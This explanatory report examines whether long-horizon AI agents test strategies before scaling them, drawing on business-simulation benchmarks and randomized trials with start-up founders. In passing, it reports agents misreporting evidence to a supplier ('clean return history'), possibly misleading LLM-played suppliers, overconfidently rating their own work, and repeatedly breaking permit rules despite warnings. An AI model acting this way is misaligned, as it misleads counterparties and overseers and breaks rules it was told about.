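# Training agents to test their own strategy before scaling it up

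## What it means for an agent to test a strategy before scaling it

A long-horizon agent is a language model that uses software tools to work towards one goal over hundreds or thousands of steps. It might run a small online shop for a simulated year, or spend a day trying to make another model more accurate. These agents usually choose a strategy early, such as which customers to sell to and how, and then spend most of their budget carrying it out. If the strategy depends on a false belief about the customers, carrying it out well will not make it succeed. Testing a strategy before scaling it up means running a small trial that could expose the false belief while most of the budget is unspent.

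Testing a strategy before scaling it has become a practical matter because agents can now take on longer jobs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, measures the length of a job by how long a human expert needs for it. An agent's "time horizon" is the job length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evidence in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that call for judgment than on coding. One judgment task was to design a new evaluation of AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Choosing a strategy is closer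 to that kind of task than to coding, since no program can check on the day of the choice whether customers will buy.

### How a long-horizon agent works

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model reads its goal and the history so far, then writes out an action, such as a web search, a piece of code or an instruction to an e-mail program. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. It carries out the action and adds the result to the text that the model reads before writing its next action. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that the harness, more often than the model, limits how long a task an agent can finish.

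An agent needs to remember which of its beliefs it has tested. A model can take in a limited amount of text at once, and Anthropic notes that recall gets less accurate as the text grows. On long jobs, the harness replaces old history with a summary, or the agent keeps notes in a file and reads them back later. Summaries lose details that turn out to matter later, and one of these could easily be whether a belief was tested or guessed. A guess made at step 10 and recorded as a plain statement looks just like a finding by step 500.

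The agent also has a budget. In METR's evaluations, this is a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In a business task, it also includes money. In this report, commitment means using up money, time, computing power or reputation that the agent cannot fully recover. Reputation is easy to overlook, but a customer who has deleted one bad offer may not open the next.

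An agent can be good at choosing a strategy and bad at carrying it out, or the reverse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separates planning (deciding which steps to take, and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). Its experiment gave models a complete plan and all the knowledge it required, so they only had to look up each word's number in a short dictionary and keep a running total. When they couldn't reason before answering, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in that experiment fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, could execute more than 2,100 steps.

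Their arithmetic shows why small gains in reliability matter so much. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never repairs an error. Its chance of *t* perfect steps is *p*<sup>*t*</sup>, which falls to one half at *t* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*, or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%. Real agents do repair errors, so the formula is only a guide. It also covers only execution, not whether the strategy is sound. An agent selling a product by e-mail could improve from 99% to 99.9% and send ten times as many e-mails without a mistake, while still sending them to people who don't want the product.

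In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions by moving from fact to fact through a network. They kept the model fixed and varied only how it planned. Accuracy fell quickly as the required path got longer, and they traced most of the decline to short-sighted commitments near the start. Settling on a strategy before the evidence justifies it, and no longer testing alternatives, is called premature commitment. The network was guaranteed to contain the answer, which makes it a much simpler setting than a market, so the study is better evidence of how premature commitment causes failure than of how common it is.

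### The dentist example

The running example is an agent that has a software tool to sell and plans to spend $10,000 on e-mail offers to dentists. The campaign returns $25,000 if dentists buy at the rate the agent assumes, and nothing if they do not. Real campaigns can also return amounts in between, but the all-or-nothing payoff makes the reasoning easier to follow. The strategy is to sell to dentists by e-mail. Its core assumption, the belief that must be true for the strategy to work, is that dentists who receive this offer buy at the assumed rate.

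The agent can spend another $500 on a pilot, which is a small, cheap run of the strategy, or of one part of it, to inform the decision to scale up. In this case, it would send the real offer to a small sample of the dentists and count the purchases. Scaling up would mean running the full campaign, which would raise the commitment from a small share of the budget to most of it.

A pilot is a falsification check only if at least one possible result would make the agent drop or change the strategy. Suppose hardly any dentists buy, and the agent concludes that the subject line needs work and sends the other e-mails anyway. If it would have explained away every other result too, it has spent $500 on a pilot that could not change its plan. The simplest way to make a pilot a falsification check is to set a stopping rule, which is a result, written down before the test, at which the agent abandons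 or revises the strategy. For example, the agent could do so if fewer than a set number of dentists have bought by a fixed date.

Decision theorists would call the pilot exploration, which is acting to learn which option is best, and the full campaign exploitation, which is acting on the option that now looks best. Every dollar and day spent on one is unavailable for the other. Models can show some grasp of this trade-off and then fail to use it. *AllocBench* (2026) tested how four models decided when to spend a limited budget as items of different classes went by. When the task was abstract, all four usually waited to see whether a class recurred before committing to it. When the same information and streams were presented as a choice about tools, they mostly did not wait. Claude Opus 4.8 committed at first sight 4% of the time in the abstract version and 99% of the time in the tool version;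 for GPT-5.6 Sol the figures were 24% and 100%. Budgeting for tools is different from choosing a market, but the gap suggests that an agent's performance on a textbook version of the problem may not predict what it will do in practice.

Reinforcement learning could close such a gap. An agent takes actions in an environment, and a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number, the reward. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, which is how it chooses an action in a given situation, so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. If the reward is final profit, a lucky agent that skips the pilot scores $500 more than a careful one whose pilot succeeds. The reward can show whether piloting first raises average profit only over many runs, including those where dentists do not buy. Chen and colleagues find the same difficulty across the field, with a single final score becoming less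 informative as tasks get longer. This is why there is interest in process measures, which score how an agent reached its result rather than how good the result was.

### Checks that leave the assumption untested

The agent in the example can do a lot of checking without learning anything about dentists. It might write unit tests, which are short programs that confirm that a piece of code gives the right output, and find that every link in its mailing script works and no dentist gets the offer twice. These tests are useful, and running the code gives real feedback, but they only compare an output with a specification. The campaign can meet its specification and still sell nothing. Whether a test checks the strategy depends on the strategy's core assumption. If that assumption were that the software can process a million records an hour, running the code would be the right check. METR builds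 its tasks with clear success criteria that a program can score, so passing the test is nearly the same as reaching the goal in those tasks. It also cautions that most jobs are messier.

Self-criticism is a more tempting substitute, since it takes only a few more paragraphs of text. When a model revises its own answer without new outside evidence, researchers call it intrinsic self-correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models of the time struggled to fix their reasoning this way, and recommended outside feedback wherever it was available. That conclusion now looks too sweeping. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and a second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on average.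 On a reasoning benchmark, the gains were larger for tasks whose answers were easier to verify.

The second pass also makes some answers worse. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) studied 29 open-weight models. Revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 17.4% to 43.0%, but it also made 19.1% of the initially correct answers wrong. On yes-or-no reading questions, it lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested. Stav's puzzles suggest that revision is likely to help when everything needed to check the answer is already on the page. In the dentist plan, self-criticism could catch a budget that adds up to $11,000 and flag the purchase rate as a guess. It may even produce a better guess from what the model learned in training, but it cannot provide a count of dentists who bought.

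An agent's confidence is also a poor substitute for a test. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to judge finished code repairs written by the same underlying model. The reviewers could read the code but had no test results. Those running on GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average 73% chance of success, but only 35% of the repairs worked. Telling reviewers to look for bugs instead of confirming correctness reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. However, GPT's estimates fell almost equally for good and bad repairs, so it became little better at telling them apart. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered their estimates more for the bad repairs, but the sample of 100 tasks was too small to be conclusive.

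In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure, with tasks chosen so that a model could do about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Pilots can help by supplying evidence to correct such estimates. But every model was still overconfident after its run of failures, and only some, including the Claude Sonnet models, became selective enough to earn much more. An agent does not always change its behavior after seeing a bad result, which is a reason to fix the stopping rule before the result comes in.

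More detailed planning has the same weakness as self-criticism. The agent can divide the campaign into forty subtasks, with a schedule and a reserve for delays, and every subtask will still depend on the guess about dentists. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in a text maze of nine rooms. When they gave models statistical hints, for instance that one room lay west of another 83% of the time, the models wrote them into their plans almost as if they were facts. The hints were accurate, and the researchers did not try false ones, so the harm from a bad hint is a reasonable inference and not a measured result.

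### The case for acting at once

The strongest figures in favor of planning on assumptions come from the same maze. Huang, Cao and colleagues compared agents that planned all the way to the goal by assuming what they had not seen with agents that planned only from what they had seen. Both solved similar shares of the problems. With reliable hints, the agents that made assumptions needed around 40% fewer calls to the model, though more of their attempts failed along the way. Without hints, they saved few calls and failed far more often. The researchers recommend committing early where prior knowledge is good and failures are easy to undo, such as a wrong click on a familiar website, and caution where failures are serious or permanent, as in a laboratory procedure. They have not tested this advice in either setting. Chen and colleagues cite another experiment, on well-defined data tasks, in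 which agents that wrote a full plan and revised it only when necessary were as accurate as agents that reconsidered at every step, and used a third to half as many tokens.

A capable agent may be right to skip the pilot. If it already has sales records showing that dentists buy at the assumed rate, a $500 pilot would add little information. Waiting for purchases also takes time, and if there is a rival or a deadline, the delay may cost more than the e-mails. Small samples can also mislead, and a few unlucky days could lead the agent to cancel a campaign that would have returned $25,000. If the agent can stop the full campaign after spending the first $1,000, that initial spending already serves as a kind of pilot.

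The agent has to estimate the value of information, which is how much knowing a test result before making a decision raises the decision's expected payoff. In the dentist example, this depends on how likely the agent thinks the core assumption is to be true, how often the pilot would give a misleading result, and whether any result would make the agent keep its $10,000.

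## How agents fail in long business simulations

With a simulated company, researchers can run an agent through the same market several times and measure how much money it has left. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published an early example, Vending-Bench, in February 2025. In it, a model ran a single vending machine for up to 2,000 steps. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *E-Commerce Bench*, credit Vending-Bench with exposing failures of long-term coherence, meaning that models could not keep a business on a consistent course. Vending-Bench's successor, Vending-Bench 2, simulates a full year and adds suppliers that cheat, deliveries that fail and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's final balance, averaged over five runs.

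*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 in Vending-Bench 2. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about eleven times as much, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores. This is an estimate, so a person may never have earned that much.

A high balance in a vending simulation does not prove that the strategy was good. Language models play the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues warn that such a supplier can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. Fan and colleagues similarly warn that an eloquent agent could talk a supplier below its minimum price. An agent that makes its money by misleading suppliers has not shown that it understands its customers. Both teams therefore built simulations in which fixed rules decide nearly everything that affects money.

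### Half the companies went bankrupt

In CEO-Bench (June 2026), the agent runs a fictional subscription-software company for 500 simulated days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, its score is the cash it holds at the end, and the run stops if cash falls below zero. The 26 customer groups differ in what they will pay, what quality they expect and which advertising channels reach them. The agent can see sales, cancellations, support tickets and social media posts, but not how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay. Like the plan involving dentists, any strategy in this market has core assumptions about whether a certain group will buy at a certain price and whether a certain channel will reach it.

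Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with: Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million in its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, but their best runs ended with between $44,000 and $365,000. All the runs used the same random seed, which fixes the simulator's chance events, yet GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. Because the same model can succeed or fail in the same market, a single final score is weak evidence about how it works.

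A simple program that never called a language model beat all of them, making $15.76 million. It set its prices once, sold to the same customer group throughout, and bought no market research. Each day it spent $6,000 improving the product for that group and $750 advertising to it.

The program never reconsidered its strategy during its recorded run, yet it beat agents that could reconsider theirs every week. Its strategy had been tested before that run began, so the result is not a good argument against testing. In a grid search, the researchers combined two price lists, two rules for choosing customers, three spending levels and two cash reserves into 24 versions, ran each for the full 500 days, and kept the best. They used the agents' random seed, so the program was tuned on the same market in which it was later compared with the agents. It also placed its advertising using the simulator's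 own table of which channel worked best for each group, which the agents could not see.

An agent had only one company and no table to consult. The $15.76 million therefore shows roughly what a good strategy is worth once somebody has found it, but is weak evidence of what a simple rule would earn in an unfamiliar market. The paper gives the final cash of only two versions, the winner and one that differed only in its cash reserve and ended with the same amount. Finding the right version would have mattered little if the other 22 had done almost as well, but a great deal if most of them had gone bankrupt.

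### Trying many things is not the same as testing them

Chen and colleagues report that stronger models try a wider range of strategies. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 was still adjusting its plan near the end. Claude Opus 4.8 tried many approaches early and became passive after building up cash, while Claude Opus 4.7 soon settled into spending less and waiting. The two stronger models also spread their actions more evenly across the available tools.

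This is suggestive, but it comes from the best runs of three models. The causation could also run the other way, because a company with money can afford to try things, while one running out has to cut costs. Changing strategy also isn't a falsification check, since an agent could switch from one untested idea to another every month and still look very exploratory on this measure.

Another measure in the same study comes closer to showing whether agents tested their choices. Chen and colleagues calculated the share of each agent's advertising for a customer group that went to the most effective channel for that group. Random guessing would give 20%. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did better than that, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 did worse. These three agents could have compared the channels by spending a small sum on each. But a low score does not prove that they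 never ran such a test, because they may have had the figures in their database and either not looked at them or misread them.

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, August 2026) gives an agent $80,000 to run a simulated shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses in other countries. Each run compresses a year's festivals and seasons into 30 simulated days. The researchers ran 15 models ten times each, and 51% of the runs lost money. Average final worth ranged from $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro down to $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5. Only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 kept their starting capital in every run.

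The best strategy the researchers wrote reached $436,195 using only information available to the agents. It treats each pairing of a product and a country as a bet. It starts with an estimate of demand, buys small amounts of many products, and revises its estimates as sales come in. This is Bayesian updating, in which stronger evidence shifts an estimate further. The strategy can then spend more on products that sell, and it spends less overall when its portfolio is weak. It bought 52 different products, while Gemini 3.1 Pro bought seven on average and GPT-5.6 Sol eight.

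The strategy also kept higher margins, reinvested its cash more often and paid no fines, so the small first purchases can't be credited with the whole difference. Starting small protected the capital of another of the researchers' strategies, the "inventory-light broker", but did not by itself make that capital grow. The broker also takes small positions and buys more only after sales come in, yet it ended with about $144,000, less than the three best models. It was designed to avoid the risk of owning stock, and it also avoided paid advertising.

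### What small tests earned

Pan and colleagues also compared simple scripted policies to check that their simulation rewards sensible behavior. A script that chose products using evidence about demand and costs, then adjusted later purchases according to sales, ended with $144,069 on average. One that bought only the cheapest products ended with $80,433, and one that bought in bulk without using the evidence ended with $65,816, well below its starting capital.

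The successful script both read what was already known and learned from its own sales, and the reading may explain most of its large gain. Public information in this market ranked the opportunities almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.972 with the true ranking. Using it also identified the strongest country for a product category 93.3% of the time, compared with 13.3% without it. When a free lookup is that accurate, a paid pilot adds little information about demand. The dentist agent has no such table of demand, so it would learn more from a pilot.

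The advertising scripts separate testing from reading more clearly. A policy that began with small experiments added $21.45 of net worth per advertising dollar, while one that spent heavily without checking returns added $4.94. Pan and colleagues count this as a success for small tests. But the heavy spender used almost six times as much money, so it seems to have gained more in total, roughly $2,900 for every $2,145 the careful policy gained. A pilot helps mainly through what the agent does next, and an agent that finds a profitable campaign but keeps it tiny wastes much of what it learned.

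Checking first could also be worth very little. In one comparison, a script that acted on every rumor of rising demand finished with $109,183, and one that waited for supporting evidence finished with $115,791. Ignoring the rumors was much worse, at $91,883. In a similar comparison using disruptions to suppliers and routes, the script that waited for confirmation finished only about $200 behind the one that reacted to everything.

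The language models' own runs contain a few real tests. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol started three small advertising campaigns, and all three lost money at first. It stopped two and cut the third to $2 a day, after which that campaign made $151.82 in profit. This cheap test changed the model's plan, but it also shows the risk of strict stopping rules, since a rule to end every campaign with an early loss would have ended the profitable one too. GLM-5.2 also noticed that it was advertising on a route that lost money, but it did not act on this consistently, and repeatedly stopped and restarted the spending.

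### A warehouse full of untested stock

E-Commerce Bench (August 2026) provides the clearest example of an expensive untested strategy. Its agents start with ¥100,000 and run up to four online stores for a simulated year, bargaining with suppliers, about a quarter of whom are fraudulent. Fan and colleagues ran 18 models five times each. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of ¥1.43 million and Qwen3.5-Plus with about ¥1,100. Ten of the 90 runs went bankrupt, usually after the agent bought stock it could not sell.

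Fan and colleagues follow one of these bankruptcies day by day. Qwen3.5-Plus opened four stores on January 1 and soon spent about three fifths of its money on stock. It sold 1,428 units in 130 days, and on May 1 it still had 1,570 in the warehouse, which cost more than ¥400 a day to store. Its account was overdrawn the next day, and it went bankrupt after ten days overdrawn.

The strategy depended on these products selling fast enough to pay for four stores. The agent could have discovered the problem within days by opening one store with a small amount of stock, because it could look up each day's sales the next morning. Even in this case, the agent made another mistake besides skipping the test. It placed half of its 24 orders with fraudulent suppliers at inflated prices, so it would have been in some trouble with a smaller warehouse too.

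Agents rarely experimented with prices. Only 0.66% of their actions changed a price, and nine of the 18 models averaged fewer than three such actions a year. One action can change many prices at once, so agents could still have run an occasional well-designed trial, but regular trials are unlikely. Without testing, they could not have guessed that in some product categories a discount below the usual market price reduces sales. However, season, promotions and the store's reputation also affect sales, and agents cannot see how large these effects are. The researchers conclude that the exact response to price stays hidden all year. A rough trial could still help an agent choose between two prices, but the agent would have to allow for a lot of noise.

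A successful small trial may also fail to predict results at a larger scale. In this simulation, similar products compete for the same limited demand. On one promotion day, an accessory would have sold about 128 units under the rest of the sales formula, but the limits on its category and store reduced this to nine. An agent that tested one accessory, saw it sell well and then bought ten similar ones could lose money even if it ran the test properly and made no arithmetic errors.

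In another run, the agent started with a small order but judged the result too soon. GPT-5.5 bought 12 smartphones from a supplier that ships defective goods. By August 6 it had sold four and found no returns, so it ordered 20 more at a higher price, telling the supplier that the phones had a "clean return history". Returns in this simulation take three to seven days to arrive, and all four sales were more recent than that. Ten days later, customers were returning half of the phones sold from that batch.

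### Failures with other causes

Many of the losses had little to do with strategy. Business Arena fines agents for selling in a country without the required permits, and the fines rise with each violation. For the six models with the lowest average results, average fines equaled about 60% to 100% of the average loss. On average, DeepSeek V4 Pro ended $39,196 below its starting capital and paid $39,650 in fines. These figures do not show what the model would have earned legally, because the illegal sales also brought in revenue. But agents could look up the permit rules without running a market test. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro received an explicit warning and recognized that a certificate was missing, but never applied for it. It finished that run with 34 violations and $80,000 in fines.

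Other agents made calculation errors. MiniMax M2.5 wrote a pricing program that set the same price for a product in every country, even though the agent had recognized that shipping and tariffs differed. In that run, 98 of 142 orders sold for less than they cost to supply. A pilot might have revealed the loss, but the agent could have found it for free by calculating from numbers it already had.

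Lost memory is harder to distinguish from a lack of testing, because an agent that forgets a result behaves much like one that never obtained it. In CEO-Bench, the harness clears the agent's history at the start of each week and keeps only its instructions and a notes file, so the agent loses any test result it has not written down. E-Commerce Bench removes the oldest text when the history reaches 120,000 tokens and lets the agent keep up to 20 notes, but only 2.1% of agents' actions involved notes. Of 2,180 searches for products or suppliers, 746 repeated an earlier search word for word.

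Fan and colleagues' study of repeat purchases shows how much information agents can waste this way. Each supplier has a hidden minimum price for each item, which stays the same all year. When an honest supplier accepts a price, the agent learns that the minimum is no higher than that, so it could start the next negotiation from its best past price. The researchers examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier and measured how much more the agent paid than its lowest previous price. They then compared this with the result of putting the same prices in a random order.

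Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of bargaining prices down over the year. Fifteen did significantly worse than a random ordering of prices, so their prices tended to rise. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview did clearly better than chance. Its developer, Alibaba's Qwen team, also built the benchmark, although the comparison with a random order is the same for every model. The researchers offer three explanations for the failure: the harness deleted old prices, agents rarely used their notes, and a model's parameters do not change during a run. They cannot tell from their data which is correct. In all three cases, the agent had already obtained the information and failed to use it, so more tests would not necessarily have helped.

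Markets also change after a test. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor from CEO-Bench, the task became significantly easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Competitors in that simulation raise customers' expectations, so a product that passed a fair test in the first month can fail later. In that case, the agent's mistake may be not retesting the product rather than scaling it up too early.

The length of the task explains only part of the difficulty. In a 50-day version of CEO-Bench, no tested model finished with more than its starting cash. Fifty days may be too short for a good strategy to make a profit, so these results don't necessarily mean that the agents' strategies were bad from the beginning. Claude Fable 5's best full-length run fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 before growing to $12.6 million. A stopping rule based only on cash could have ended that run, which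 was the most successful of any model.

### Attributing a poor score to a missing test

These papers do not measure how much of the failure comes from untested strategies. The error analysis in E-Commerce Bench comes closest to breaking down the causes. It uses ten rules to detect mistakes automatically and counts the runs in which each mistake occurred. None of the rules checks whether the agent tried a small order before a large one, but readers can judge from the paper's descriptions of each mistake where a small order might have helped.

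| Mistake | Runs affected, out of 90 | Could a small first order have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 10 | Probably, where unsold stock was the cause |
| Overdrawn account when the store's online wallet held enough to cover it | 10 | No |
| Paying a supplier that uses false offers to raise the price | 32 | Only with another supplier's price to compare |
| Paying a supplier that delivers too little or sends defective goods | 35 | Yes, if the agent waited for deliveries and returns |
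| Ordering the same item again from a fraudulent supplier | 38 | The first order was already a test, if its result had arrived |
| Accepting an honest supplier's first price | 58 | No, but a lower counter-offer would have been a free test |
| Paying more on repeat orders | 44 of the 88 runs checked | No |
| Repeating a search word for word | 76 | No |
| Letting customers' orders expire in the first two weeks | 21 | No |
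| Letting customers' orders expire in the last two weeks | 11 | No |

The counts do not measure how much harm each mistake did. Repeating a search wastes ten simulated minutes, while bankruptcy ends the business. Models that made fewer kinds of mistake also did not end up richer. GPT-5.6 Sol spent an average of ¥689,000 a run with fraudulent suppliers and still made the most money. Most of these suppliers deliver at least part of what the agent paid for, and a fast-growing business can absorb the loss. Testing every supplier carefully might have saved GPT-5.6 Sol some of that money, but it would also have used up the simulation's limited working hours.

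A researcher can't tell from an agent's final balance whether a poor result was due to a missing test. The researcher would also need to know what the agent believed and what evidence it had when it committed its money, and how it would have responded to a test result. GLM-5.2 kept returning to advertising despite evidence that the ads were losing money, so another pilot might not have helped.

Business Arena can save a run and later restore everything, including the market, the agent's files and the text the model was reading. A researcher could stop a run just before a bulk order and continue it twice, once with the order as planned and once with a small test order first. Repeating this over many runs would give an estimate of the test's dollar value, including cases where it only caused delay.

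Pan and colleagues also used the feature to continue runs of Qwen 3.8 Max Preview in several ways at once, keeping the two that looked best at regular intervals. Choosing every five days led to a final worth of $108,878, and choosing every day led to $93,111. They suggest that one day is too short for the effects of buying, delivery and pricing to appear. This is plausible and fits the case of the defective phones. However, ordinary runs of the same model had a standard deviation of about $51,000, so a gap of less than $16,000 between two searches could easily be chance.

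## What trials with founders show about testing first

Start-up founders, like long-horizon agents, have to decide whether to test an idea before scaling it up. Management researchers have already run a similar comparison with founders, randomly assigning them to one of two courses and teaching only one group to form and test hypotheses. They then followed both groups for months to see who changed strategy, who closed down and who earned money.

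### Lean experimentation as a procedure

The founders' method has two well-known sources. In "Discovery-Driven Planning" (1995), Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan advised managers to start from the profit a new venture needs and work backwards to what must be true for the venture to earn it. Managers write these assumptions down and plan milestones that test them before the next large expense. Eric Ries's *The Lean Startup* (2011) made this kind of testing popular among founders. It recommends building a "minimum viable product", the simplest version from which a founder can learn how real customers behave. The first founder trial built its course on Ries's method, as one of the researchers explains in Leaderonomics' *Is There a Scientific Formula For Start-up Success?*

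In this procedure, a founder lists the assumptions behind a plan and picks the riskiest, meaning the one that would do the most damage if false and has the least evidence behind it. The founder tests that assumption with the cheapest product that can do so, then continues, changes course (called a pivot) or stops.

The dentist agent could do the same. Suppose its software sells for $250 and the campaign reaches 5,000 dentists. The campaign needs 100 sales to return $25,000, so one dentist in 50 has to buy. The plan also depends on the e-mails getting past spam filters and the software being able to read dentists' existing records, but the agent can check both for almost nothing. That leaves the purchase rate as the riskiest assumption. The agent may not need finished software to test the rate, since a web page with a description, a price and a way to order in advance would show whether dentists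 try to buy.

### What the courses taught

*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) reports the first trial, which involved 116 Italian start-ups. Both groups of founders attended ten sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. The researchers taught one group to predict how their ideas would perform and to test those predictions rigorously, and left the control group to follow their intuition.

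*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined this trial with three later ones, for a total of 759 firms. In these trials, all the founders learned the same tools, including customer interviews, surveys and A/B tests. In an A/B test, a firm shows different versions of something to two randomly assigned groups of users and compares the results. The control founders could use the tools however they liked, while the others first had to set out a theory of why customers would value their business, derive hypotheses from it, and only then use the tools to test them.

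The trials measure what founders gain from deciding beforehand what they want to learn from a test, rather than comparing founders who test with founders who don't. This comparison is useful for agents because the agents in the business simulations could also have run small tests at any time.

One founder in the London trial sold consumer electronics. He theorized that customers know little about technology and only want to solve a specific problem, so he should advertise solutions instead of products. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as the right card for a particular device, and these sold much better than the cards he advertised as usual. Memory cards grew to a third of his business.

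Most founders changed their habits less than this. Research assistants interviewed them by telephone and scored their use of theories, hypotheses and tests from 0 to 5. The training raised the average score by only 0.32 points.

### Effects on closing, changing course and revenue

According to Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, 49% of the trained founders in the first trial switched ideas at least once, compared with 21% of the control group. Within nine months, 40% of the trained founders and 35% of the control group had stopped work on their idea, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

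The later trials had the opposite emphasis. The table shows Camuffo and colleagues' estimates of how much the training changed each outcome. The *p*-value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least this large if the training had no effect.

| Trial | Firms | Share closing down, in percentage points | Changes of course per firm | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 (0.647) | +0.26 (0.021) | +€10,799 (0.125) |
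| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 (0.044) | +0.01 (0.860) | +€1,517 (0.136) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 (0.084) | −0.47 (0.194) | +€3,254 (0.027) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 (0.035) | −0.04 (0.588) | +€12,228 (0.164) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 (0.001) | −0.05 (0.486) | +€6,999 (0.030) |

The effect on closing down is the most convincing because it has the same sign in every trial. Trained founders also closed about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. In the first trial, trained founders changed course more often, but this did not happen again in later trials. Across all four trials, trained founders were 8.3 percentage points more likely to change course exactly once and 3.7 points less likely to do so more than twice. Camuffo and colleagues interpret this as more focused search, which is plausible, but they arrived at that interpretation after the simpler prediction had failed.

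The revenue effect is much less certain. Many firms earned nothing, while the largest earner took in about €1.49 million. With roughly 380 firms in each group, that one firm raised its group's average by about €3,900, more than half of the estimated effect.

The London trial's result depends heavily on the largest earners. Novelli and Spina (*Making business model decisions like scientists*, 2024) analyzed revenue on a logarithmic scale, which gives those earners less weight. The average effect was then slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

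Novelli and Spina also found that the training raised revenue for some founders and lowered it for others. Before the course, they asked each founder how likely a radical change to the business was. The average answer was 44%, and trained founders at that level ended with 13% less revenue than the control group. Trained founders who put the chance at about 17% ended with 38% more.

This result is a problem for the advice to test early, because founders with unsettled plans should have the most to learn. Novelli and Spina argue that the trained founders in this group began to question everything, including whom to sell to, while similar founders in the control group pursued whatever opportunity came up. The trained founders in this group also became less certain about their future revenue, which supports this explanation. The study followed firms for only nine months, so it cannot show whether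 the rethinking helped them later.

### Whether closing down is a good result

The closure rate would also rise if a course made founders close good businesses. In Camuffo and colleagues' simple model, a founder estimates an idea's probability of success, *p*, and commits if *p* is above some threshold. Otherwise, the founder moves to another idea that seems likely to clear the threshold, or closes if there is none. Training could raise *p* by helping founders find better ideas, and could also raise the threshold by making them more doubtful. Since closures went up, the researchers conclude that doubt had the stronger effect on whether founders closed. A higher threshold saves money on bad ideas but also rejects some good ones, and the trials can't show what the closed firms would have earned.

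Better evidence on this point comes from the United States. In *Learning to Quit?*, Bailey, Fehder and colleagues (2024) randomly offered some of 553 technology and science start-ups a course of six four-hour sessions. All the firms received $1,000. Firms offered the course were more likely to close and closed sooner. They were also more likely to raise venture capital, and raised more of it, even counting the firms that had closed. Their peak employment was 21% to 28% higher.

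The course increased funding, which suggests it did more than discourage founders. But it covered entrepreneurship in general, so founders may have learned how to approach investors as well as when to quit. The estimates also provide slight evidence that trained founders changed direction less often, so the benefit may not have come from the kind of testing that the European courses taught.

Another trial compared two ways of dealing with uncertainty. Bocconi University reports that Gambardella and Messinese divided 308 Italian founders into three groups. One learned to think like scientists, another like designers, and the third had standard training of the same length. The science group gave up sooner but had higher average revenue, while the design group tended to keep going when they met obstacles.

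### Start-ups that chose to test, and start-ups that grew early

Studies of existing firms cover far more start-ups than the trials. *Experimentation and Startup Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2019) followed 35,000 start-ups between 2015 and 2018 and recorded when each adopted A/B testing software. Only 7.6% used it at the start. Firms that adopted it had 11% more page views and introduced new products at a 9% to 18% higher rate. They also had more weeks with no visitors and more weeks with over 100,000 page views. The researchers suggest that testing helps young firms fail faster and older ones grow. The published version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (2022), reports a much larger benefit, a 30% to 100% improvement in performance after a year of use.

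These figures can't prove that testing caused the improvement, because the firms chose whether and when to adopt the software. A start-up that has just raised money might hire engineers, buy advertising and install testing software in the same month. Its traffic would grow even if it never ran a test. Comparing a firm with its own past removes lasting differences, such as a talented founder, but not other changes made when the firm adopts the software. Random assignment deals with both problems, so the founder trials are better evidence of cause even though they are much smaller.

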